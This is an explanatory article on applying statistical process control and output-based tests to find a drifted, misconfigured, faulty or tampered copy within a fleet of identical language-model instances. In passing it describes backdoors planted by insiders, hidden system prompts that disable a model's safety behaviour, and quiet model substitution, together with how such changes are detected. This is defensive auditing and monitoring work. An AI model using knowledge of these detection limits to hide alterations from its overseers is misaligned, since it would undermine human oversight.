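# Statistical process control for finding the anomalous copy among identical AI systems

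## What identical copies share and how one can come to differ

Statistical process control is a family of methods for telling whether a repeated process still behaves as it used to. It comes from factories, where an inspector measures a part every hour or so, plots the measurement on a chart, and looks for a cause when a point falls outside the normal range. Operators of AI models face a similar problem. A company that offers a large language model (a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time) usually runs many copies of it at once. One copy can drift, break or be tampered with while the others work normally, so only the users who reach that copy get worse or stranger answers.

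*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes trustworthy deployment of language models as a problem of statistical process control. As of October 2026, though, no published study appears to have run control charts across the copies of a single language model. The case for doing so draws on industrial statistics on parallel machines, the mathematics of detecting changes in many data streams, and recent tests of whether a company has changed the model behind its public interface.

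### One model, many copies

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called its weights. To serve more requests than one machine can handle, an operator loads the same file on many machines. vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment*, part of the documentation for an open-source program that runs language models, describes this setup, in which each separate instance processes its own batches of requests. A large model may not fit on one chip, so a single copy often spans several. An example from AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, runs 4 complete, independent copies of a model on 32 processor cores, with 8 cores for each copy.

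A router sits in front of the copies and passes each incoming request to one of them. Ray's *Data parallel attention*, from the documentation of another serving framework, describes a router that balances the load across copies. Some routers also tend to send a user's later requests to the same copy as the first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) calls this "sticky" routing. It concentrates harm, because a user who reaches a bad server will probably reach it again with the next message.

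A running model includes its weights, settings such as the numerical precision of the arithmetic, and usually a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the operator places before each user's text. A *copy* is one running instance of a model, including its settings and any system prompt, that ought to behave like all the others. A *fleet* is all the copies that ought to be identical. Both definitions use "ought" because even healthy copies do not behave identically.

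### Why healthy copies disagree

The most obvious reason is deliberate. At each step the model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly across tokens instead of concentrating it on the highest-scoring ones. At temperature 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding), which should remove the randomness.

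In practice it doesn't, because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example in which $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums.

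Other users' traffic changes the order of the additions. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, because chips work more efficiently that way, and the software splits up the sums to suit the batch size. When the server is busier, the batches are larger, the sums are split differently, and the scores differ in their last digits. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that these differences arise because the chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. It says that the same batch gives the same result, bit for bit, but a user can't control which other requests are in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same account, but it builds on the lab's work, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

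In his main experiment, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, and asked for 1,000 tokens each time. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". By the end there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. He then swapped in routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This is one prompt on one model, so the figure of 80 can't be generalized, but the before-and-after comparison is good evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the differences. The fix also slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the best version of the new routines.

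Identical copies disagree much more often when they run on different types of chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three open models with greedy decoding on three types of NVIDIA chip. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least one pair of chip types for 31% to 100% of the problems. On a single chip type, changing the make-up of the batch altered up to 25% of the answers.

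A token flips when rounding differences favour the second-ranked candidate by more than the gap between it and the leading one. That gap is below 0.1 (in natural-logarithm units) for about 1% of tokens, and a change of chip type typically moves it by about 0.06. Half of those movements favour the token that was already ahead. These figures give a rough chance of 0.3% per token that it flips. The chance of at least one flip is then about 45% over an answer of 200 tokens and about 95% over 1,000 tokens.

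Some of this variation affects the quality of the answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, again with greedy decoding. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Both fell to zero when the arithmetic used 32 bits per number instead of 16. The same model's accuracy varied much less on MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Still, an operator who scored each copy on a short test could easily mistake a sound copy for a faulty one.

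Copies can also differ because their users send different requests. A sticky router, which keeps each session on the same copy, increases this difference. If one copy holds a dozen long programming sessions, its answers will contain more code than its neighbours', and a comparison of live traffic will detect that difference in users.

### What makes one copy truly different

Wrong configuration is the best-documented cause of differences between identical copies. In 2025, some requests to a Claude model went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs, and users got worse answers. The error can be very small. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so when a series of runs went past midnight, nominally identical set-ups received different inputs. This caused up to 37.6% divergence between chip types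 that would otherwise have shown none, and it looked just like a hardware effect.

Real hardware faults can be harder to see. In a silent data corruption, a chip computes a wrong result and gives no error signal. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices in its own data centres, and says that some devices fail their checks only after months of use. At that rate, a fleet of 500 copies with 8 chips each would contain about four faulty chips, so about one copy in 125 would have one. This estimate is rough because Meta does not say what period the rate covers, and a faulty chip may give wrong results only on certain data or at certain temperatures.

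In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre chip while it ran 63 small test programs. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 hung or raised an error. Software checks often look for infinities and for "not a number", the marker of an impossible calculation, but these made up only 1.01% of the corrupted values. About half were zeros, and 48% were ordinary-looking numbers. Since the test programs were single arithmetic operations, the study doesn't show how often a defect would visibly change a language model's answer. Meta warns that corrupted results can reach thousands of users when a model is in service, and that small deviations take extensive debugging to trace, but it doesn't describe a specific copy of a language model failing this way.

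There is less evidence about compressed and altered weights. Compression (quantization) stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and money but changes the outputs somewhat. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) suggest that some providers might quietly do this, or switch to lighter models at peak hours. They also suggest that an insider or a compromised supplier could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger. They confirm no case of either. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

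Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was changed. But those changes went out to the platform's users, and there is no sign that only one copy was affected. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, adds compiler optimisations and new versions of the chips' software to the list of things that can alter an output.

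Neither paper lists memory built up in use. Some AI systems write notes as they work and read them back later, so two copies that start out the same can end up behaving differently because they have had different users. It is debatable whether this counts as a fault, because the system is working as designed. But the operator can no longer expect the copies to match, and a fair comparison has to bypass or reset the memory.

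### Two kinds of variation, two kinds of shift

A fleet therefore contains many harmless differences and occasionally one that matters. Walter Shewhart, an American physicist who worked on the quality of telephone equipment, faced the same situation in manufacturing. *On Improvement of Control Chart using Repetitive Sampling for Monitoring Process Mean* (2025) dates his procedure for monitoring the mean of a process to 1924. Shewhart separated *chance causes*, the many small influences built into a process, from *assignable causes*, specific influences that somebody can find and remove. A process with only chance causes is *in control*. Its measurements still vary, but within a range that can be predicted from past measurements.

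An engineer who mistakes chance variation for a fault will pull healthy copies out of service, while one who dismisses a real fault as chance variation will leave a broken copy running.

Random sampling and batch effects are chance causes in this sense. Chauvin and colleagues observed their effects from outside by sending the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025. The log probability of a given token (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it) varied around a steady average. A fault would shift that average or widen the scatter around it.

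Chip type fits the scheme less neatly. It is built into the fleet, but its effect isn't random from one request to the next, so two copies on different chips can differ in the same way every day. A single normal range for a mixed fleet will be too wide, and a real fault on one copy can go unnoticed. It seems safer to calculate a separate range for each chip type.

Shewhart was concerned with one process at a time. With a fleet there is also the matter of how many copies have moved. Write $x_{i,t}$ for some measurement of copy $i$ at time $t$:

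$$x_{i,t} = \mu + c_t + d_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the normal level and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the chance variation. The term $c_t$ is a *common shift*, a change that affects all or most of the copies, as a software update would. The term $d_{i,t}$ is an *individual shift*, a change in one copy only, such as a failing chip might cause. Someone who watches a single copy sees only the sum, and can't tell a common shift from an individual one without comparing it to the other copies at the same moment. Faults that hit one chip type or one group of servers, as the Claude faults of 2025 did, fall between the two.

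(The vocabulary has a trap in it. Many later writers call Shewhart's chance causes "common causes". These have nothing to do with common shifts, which usually do have a specific cause.)

### Why matching files are not enough

The copies are supposed to hold the same file, which is easy to check by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short number that depends on every bit of a file, and if two checksums match, the files almost certainly do too.

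This is worth doing, and it would catch an altered or compressed file on disk. But it would miss most of the causes above, because it verifies only the stored weights. A wrong setting, a changed system prompt, a compiler bug, a misdirected request and a worn-out chip all leave the file untouched, as does any change to the weights after the software has loaded them into memory. Cooper and colleagues used the same weights on all three chip types, and the texts still differed on most problems.

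With batch-independent routines, an operator could compare outputs bit by bit instead of comparing files, at least among copies on the same chip type and software. This fails with ordinary serving software, because a model with nothing wrong with it can produce 80 different texts from the same input. Batch-independent routines would remove that chance cause of variation, so any mismatch on the same input would point to a specific cause. They are also slower, as Thinking Machines Lab measured.

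Copies are harder to keep identical when a fleet mixes chip types. Cooper and colleagues built routines that make the largest part of the calculation bit-identical across their three chip types, and only one problem in their tests still produced different text. But the gap between the two leading tokens on one chip, the H100, exactly matched the gap on the other two at only 9.6% of positions, because other parts of the calculation still ran differently on the H100.

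## Measuring a copy's behaviour from its outputs

Checksums miss most faults, and two healthy copies can give different texts for the same input. To find out whether a copy has changed, an operator therefore has to measure its behaviour numerically and compare the results statistically. The choice of measurement matters a lot, because a fault can be obvious in one measurement and invisible in another, and some measurements shift even when nothing has happened to the copy.

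### Live traffic and fixed prompts

A running fleet already produces plenty of data, such as how long the answers are, how often a copy refuses a request and how often users complain. All of these depend on what the users ask as well as on the copy. Suppose that requests fall into types, that a healthy copy averages $m_k$ on requests of type $k$, and that type $k$ makes up a share $w_{i,k}$ of the requests that reach copy $i$. The average for that copy is then

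$$\bar{x}_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, m_k$$

If programming answers average 800 tokens and all others average 300, a copy that gets 20% programming requests averages 400 tokens per answer, and an identical copy that gets 40% averages 500. The second copy's answers are 25% longer because its users make different requests, so more data would only confirm the difference.

If a router assigns requests purely at random, every copy gets the same mix on average, so it is fair to compare copies at the same hour. Sticky routing sends a user's requests to the same copy each time, so the mixes can differ and make the comparison unfair. No routing rule makes it fair to compare this week's traffic with last week's, because users change their habits.

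One partial remedy is to sort the requests into categories and compare outputs within each category. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a separate monitor for each combination of topic and quality criterion. In one test, quality fell slightly in a single topic. The separate monitors detected the drop, but a monitor that pooled all topics missed it at all three sampling budgets Li tried. Sorting removes only the differences between requests that the categories capture.

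A *probe prompt* is a fixed input that the operator sends to a copy repeatedly to measure it. Because the copies receive the same probes, differences between their users don't affect the comparison. The probes have to bypass the router to reach a particular copy, which an operator can arrange but an outside customer usually can't. Probes reveal only the faults they trigger, so short probes will miss a fault that appears only with very long inputs.

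The simplest measures from probes are the share of answers a copy gets wrong and the share of requests it refuses. Each answer yields only a yes or a no, so detecting a modest decline takes many prompts. If a healthy copy has a 90% chance of answering each prompt correctly, its score on 100 prompts will range from about 84% to 96% by chance alone. To detect a fall to 85% four times out of five, with a false alarm in 5% of checks, an operator needs about 300 prompts per check.

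The cost adds up if the checks are frequent. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five language models four times a day. The project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Pass rates also discard information about how an answer is wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on programming problems. Pairs whose outputs differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was moderate ($R^2 = 0.392$). In one pair, both versions nearly always failed, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense, a difference that a pass rate would not show.

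### Scores from another model

Many requests have no single right answer, so companies often use a second language model, a *judge*, to grade the answers. The judge is usually a model behind someone else's interface, and it can change without notice, which can shift the scores even when the answers stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines a case in which Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a set of proposals, while the proposals, prompts and threshold stayed the same. The set of proposals in the top 30% turned over by 59%, and the new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score.

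Li distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the product by using *anchors*, a fixed set of items that people have graded once and that the current judge regrades at regular intervals. Because the items and the human grades stay the same, any change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades must come from the judge, not the product. Li runs one alarm on the product's scores and another on the anchor gap. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of observations after the product alarm, Li concludes that the judge has drifted.

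Li tried this on two real changes to the judge. When a newer Gemini model silently replaced an older one, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge received a stricter grading prompt, which also pushed the product's scores down, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs. Li also tested what the paper describes as the usual industry practice, repeating an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

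Judge drift should matter less when an operator compares copies with each other. If the same judge grades every copy in the same hour, a stricter judge lowers all the scores together, so the differences between copies stay the same. This is an untested inference, and it has two weak points. A judge that gives 93% of answers the same score can no longer distinguish a bad copy from a good one, even when copies are compared with each other. The judge is also a model that probably runs as multiple copies, so one faulty copy of the judge could make a healthy copy of the product look bad.

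### Comparing the texts themselves

A tester can avoid grading by checking whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Gao and colleagues call this Model Equality Testing. They write $P$ for the probability distribution of a reference model's answers and $Q$ for the distribution of answers from an *endpoint*, an address to which customers send requests for a hosted model. The tester then looks for evidence that $P$ and $Q$ differ.

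Counting how often each answer occurs won't work, because there are too many possible answers. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, and in a small sample of 50-token answers the same text may never appear twice. Gao and colleagues therefore use a measure of similarity between texts, called a kernel. Their best one simply counts the positions at which two answers $y$ and $y'$ of up to $L$ tokens have the same token:

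$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

From this they compute the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), comparing only answers to the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

The first two terms measure how alike the answers are within each source, and the last term measures how alike they are across sources. If the two sources have the same distribution, the terms cancel to zero. With this kernel, two different distributions can also give zero.

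Even when two sources are identical, the discrepancy measured from a finite sample will differ slightly from zero. A *permutation test* shows how large a discrepancy chance can produce. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a discrepancy at least as large as the real one.

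In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked five models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles. They compared each full-precision model with compressed versions and with a watermarked one, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical pattern. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and an average of 10 continuations per fragment, the median *power* (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. Power was much lower for models that stored their weights with 16 bits instead of 32, a mild and widely accepted form of compression.

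The test also detected further training. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, they could detect the change more than half the time after a single pass through them, even when the examples were computer code and the probe prompts were Wikipedia fragments. This suggests that the probes needn't cover the same subject as the change, which is encouraging for anyone who has to choose them without knowing what will go wrong.

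In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version. These are old results about services that have since changed, but they do show how much the choice of prompts matters. The endpoints of Groq and Fireworks for Llama 3.1 8B passed with the Wikipedia prompts and failed with programming problems. Each test on a given set of prompts cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The authors disclose this, and say that Together did not see the results before publication.)

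### Ranking one answer among many

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. They send each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once, and run the same prompt 100 times on a trusted copy of their own. They then turn every answer into a score and look at where the endpoint's score falls among the $m$ reference scores. If it beats $b_i$ of them on prompt $i$ and ties with $t_i$, its rank is

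$$r_i = \frac{b_i + U_i\, t_i}{m}$$

$U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint's score is higher than 73 of the 100 reference scores, $r_i$ is 0.73. When the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely and the values of $r_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The values tend to cluster if it runs a different model.

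To score an answer, Zhu and colleagues find each token's position in the reference model's ranking of possible tokens, from most to least likely, and average the logarithms of these positions. They then rank the score from 0 to 1 against the scores of the reference model's own answers. If an endpoint favours tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, most of its answers will rank near 1. They tried four other scores and found that this one separated models best.

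To measure the bunching they use the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up the squared distances between the $n$ sorted ranks $r_{(k)}$ and the positions they would have if they were perfectly even:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - \tfrac{1}{2}}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Zhu and colleagues considered a dishonest provider that sends a fraction $q$ of requests to a cheaper model. An honest provider with one bad copy behind a router produces the same pattern, so their experiments are especially relevant to fleets. They averaged each test's power over values of $q$ between 0 and 1. When the substitute was a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, the ranking test averaged 0.642 for Llama, 0.586 for Mistral and 0.392 for Gemma, and the kernel test averaged 0.625, 0.500 and 0.214. Neither test worked on 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The ranking test averaged 0.049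 on both, about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would get by chance. Hidden system prompts that switched off a model's safety behaviour were much easier to detect, with average power of at least 0.858.

These averages flatter the tests as a way of finding one bad copy in a large fleet, where $q$ is tiny. If a share $q$ of the answers comes from an altered copy with distribution $R$, the endpoint's distribution is $(1-q)P + qR$, and it follows from the definition of the discrepancy that

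$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-q)P + qR\big) = q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P, R)$$

If one of 100 copies is bad and all receive equal traffic, the discrepancy shrinks to one ten-thousandth of its full size. The ranking test does no better, since only about one of its 100 requests would reach the bad copy. An operator who sends the probes directly to each copy avoids this dilution, because $q = 1$ for the bad one. With sticky routing, an outside tester might reach only the bad copy or never reach it.

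Both tests tolerated a change of hardware fairly well. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on two types of NVIDIA chip, the ranking test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and the kernel test in 8% to 14%. But the kernel test reported a difference every time on one commercial Mistral endpoint, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

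### Tracking log probabilities

The text of an answer contains only the tokens that the software picked. The log probabilities also tell how close the other candidates came. Chauvin and colleagues send an endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the leading candidates. They do this $N$ times on each of two occasions. Let $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ be the average log probability of token $i$ on the two occasions, and $n$ the number of different tokens that turned up. The statistic is the average absolute difference:

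$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Most interfaces return only the top 5 to 20 candidates, so a token may be missing from some responses. Chauvin and colleagues give a missing token the lowest log probability returned in that response, since its true value can't be higher. They get a p-value from a permutation test that repeatedly shuffles the $2N$ responses between the two occasions.

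Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. They took five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each, by training it a little further, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. The alterations range from barely perceptible to drastic. They report the results as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

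| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Kernel test of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap a good deal, so the overall advantage in accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. The 14 cents a year pays for one request an hour at the prices Chauvin and colleagues assumed for GPT-4.1, whereas each test in the benchmark compares ten responses with ten others. Collecting ten responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, still very little. The cheaper method also did far better on some of the smallest changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 to be deleted and the kernel test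 needed half.

All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a popular way to train a model further by adjusting a small set of added numbers. Chauvin and colleagues think this is because LoRA changes the model less. In a 0.5-billion-weight model, one step of ordinary training moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as one ordinary step. If they are right, the difficulty isn't specific to LoRA, and longer LoRA training should be easier to detect.

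They also ran the method on 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers, with one request an hour for more than four months, and identified 37 suspected changes. Each hour they computed $S$ between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before those, and kept a running mean and standard deviation of $S$ over 100 values. Instead of using the permutation test, they reported a change when $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and also above 1.0.

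The rule is much less sensitive than the benchmark results might suggest. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the log probabilities have moved by 1 on average, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A smaller change raises no alarm however long it lasts. A larger change takes time to detect because $S$ is calculated from the latest 24 responses, which at first include only a few from after the change. If the change's full size is $\Delta$, $S$ is roughly $\Delta h/24$ after $h$ hours and passes 1.0 after about $24/\Delta$ hours, so a change of size 2 takes around 12 hours to reach the threshold. Slow drift is even harder to detect because the rule compares each day only with the day before.

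The factor of 12 doesn't correspond to any known rate of false alarms. Successive values of $S$ share nearly all their data, so the usual tables for independent measurements don't apply. Chauvin and colleagues chose a demanding rule because they had no independent record of when the models changed. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one of the 37 cases the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it splits text into tokens. So the 37 are suspected changes, and nobody knows how many real ones the rule missed. Chauvin and colleagues say that better alarm rules are possible, and mention CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time,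 as one option to explore.

### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. In their second paper, they get similar sensitivity from output tokens alone by looking for prompts for which a model has two equally likely first tokens. They call these prompts *border inputs* and the method B3IT.

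A simplified case with two tokens shows why a tie is so useful. Let $g$ be the gap between their scores and $T$ the temperature. The leading token then appears with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

If a small change in the model moves the gap by $\delta$, this probability moves by about $p(1-p)\,\delta/T$. A single answer has a variance of $p(1-p)$ because of random sampling. The squared signal divided by the noise is therefore

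$$\frac{\left(p(1-p)\,\delta/T\right)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,\delta^2$$

At an exact tie, $p$ is one half and the ratio is $\delta^2/(4T^2)$, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is ahead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio goes to zero. The two cases differ little at ordinary temperatures. At $T = 1$, the ratio is $0.25\,\delta^2$ for a tie and $0.20\,\delta^2$ for a gap of 1. At $T = 0.1$, it is $25\,\delta^2$ for the tie and about $0.005\,\delta^2$ for the gap.

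Chauvin and colleagues prove the same two limits for a full model with any number of tokens. As the temperature goes to zero, the signal-to-noise ratio also goes to zero if a single token has the highest score, because a small change in the weights can't change which token that is. If two or more tokens share the highest score, the ratio goes to infinity for almost every direction of change in the weights, because even a tiny change can break the tie.

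Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, though these should be extremely rare because scores can take any value. They attribute the ties to limited numerical precision and to the nondeterminism of ordinary serving software. To find them, they send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that give more than one answer. This search should find nothing on a fleet with batch-independent routines.

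The test checks whether the same tokens still appear. The standard set-up uses five border inputs and samples each 50 times at the start and 3 times at every later check. With only three answers, an evenly split input has a one in four chance of giving the same token every time and looking as if its tie has broken, even if nothing has changed. The chance that all five inputs do this at once is only about 0.1%, if they are independent. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average the *total variation distance* over the inputs. For each input, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies of each token.

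On an extended TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method, a version of the kernel test at temperature 0, reached 0.61, or 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. Even when the only change to a model was a single step of further training, B3IT had an AUC of 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts per endpoint, and on 76% with 2,000. The figure was 78% if they also counted models that answer only after hidden or visible reasoning.

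The monitoring itself was earlier and smaller, covering 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. It found 8 lasting changes. A change counted only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more, so each detection took at least four days. One of the eight is publicly confirmed. Together AI's changelog records that the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. That is better evidence than the first study had, but replacing the whole model is about the largest change a provider could make, so detecting it is little evidence of sensitivity to small changes.

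The extreme sensitivity could be a nuisance in a fleet, because the usual rounding difference between chip types, which has no effect on most prompts, could easily break a tie. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) presents a tool that looks for bugs in serving software without relying on near-ties. If two outputs differ where the leading tokens were nearly tied, the tool treats the difference as harmless rounding. It counts a difference as evidence of a fault only when the gap was large. An operator who used border inputs would probably need to find them separately for each chip type.

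Border inputs found on one copy may not work on another. A border input for one provider's endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of also being one at another provider with the same model. For different models the ratio was 1.07, which is almost no connection. Copies in a single fleet should have more in common than endpoints at different companies, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### From endpoints to copies

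The four tests ask for quite different things:

| Test | What the endpoint must return | What else the tester needs | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | Text | Answers from a reference, or from an earlier date | 200–250 |
| Ranking test | Text | A trusted local copy with its token probabilities | 100 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | Earlier responses | 10 in the benchmark, 24 in the field |
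| Border inputs | One token at very low temperature | A search for suitable prompts | 15 |

Most of these demands matter only to outsiders. An operator has the weights and can read every log probability, so log probability tracking looks like the natural first choice. It takes little compute, is sensitive and doesn't depend on ties. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers could use it internally. Its main weakness is that it uses only the first token, so it would miss a change that affects, say, only the length of the answers.

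Operators can also run checks that outsiders can't. *DiFR* (2025) describes two ways to check a model's outputs against a trusted reference. The first runs both with the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, and compares the chosen tokens. It reliably finds wrong settings in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The second checks the model's internal calculations and can detect slight compression errors from a single token, without a shared seed.

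None of the four tests shows why two sets of outputs differ. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same limitation in another text-only test, which checks services that resell access to other companies' models. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it makes each choice. Five such questions and 250 requests were enough to detect most substitutions among 16 models. But for some models, a small change in settings triggered the test even when the model was the same. That would be a false alarm for someone trying to prove that a reseller has cheated, but it is a correct detection for a fleet operator, because a copy with the wrong settings is faulty.

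A more serious problem is that these tests check whether two distributions are exactly the same, and the output distributions of healthy copies on different chips are not. With enough data, a sufficiently sensitive test will report a difference between almost any two such copies. The operator needs to know whether a copy differs by more than it normally does, which requires a *baseline period*, a stretch of normal operation from which to estimate the usual level and variation.

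Most of these tests compare one endpoint with its own past or with a trusted reference, not with other copies behind the same router. Researchers have applied traditional *control charts* to AI systems only in a similar way. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) follows a single system of interacting AI agents over time. *SCOUT* (2026) compares equivalent copies with each other and treats the one that disagrees with a strict majority as the suspect. But it works during training, when many copies run the same calculation in step and the software can match their inputs and random numbers. Copies that serve customers don't run in step, although sending them the same probe prompts could partly restore those matched conditions.

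*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a fleet comparison for models in service. Its Stability Monitor sends each endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It mainly compares each endpoint with its own past. In controlled trials it detected a new model, compressed weights or different serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

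The monitor also compares companies that serve the same open-weight model. For each company, Leshin and colleagues measure the distance between its answers and the pooled answers of all the others, then divide by the median of these distances. A company with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the group as the typical company. The ratio rises when one company moves away from the others but not when they all shift together, which is what a fleet operator would want. But the companies use different hardware and software, so they differ from each other more than the copies in one fleet should.

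## Control limits and false alarms

All these measurements vary from day to day on a healthy copy, so an operator has to decide how large a deviation justifies an investigation. Shewhart's control chart is the simplest way to decide, and the operator can calculate how often it will be wrong.

### Building a Shewhart chart

Suppose an operator sends a copy 475 probe prompts every day and counts the wrong answers. A healthy copy gets each prompt wrong with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The share of wrong answers on a single day then has a standard deviation of

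$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{475}} = 0.01$$

which is exactly 1 percentage point (hence the odd number of prompts).

In practice the operator has to estimate the 5% from data. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) divide the work into four phases: deciding what to measure, studying a baseline period, monitoring new data, and checking periodically that the baseline still applies. They think the baseline study deserves much more attention than researchers give it, because most learning about a process happens there.

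During the baseline period, the operator plots the daily error rates in order and looks for days that stand out. If a day's unusual rate has a known cause, such as a mistake in the answer key, the operator removes that day. Unusual days without a known cause should stay in, because removing them would make the copy seem steadier than it is.

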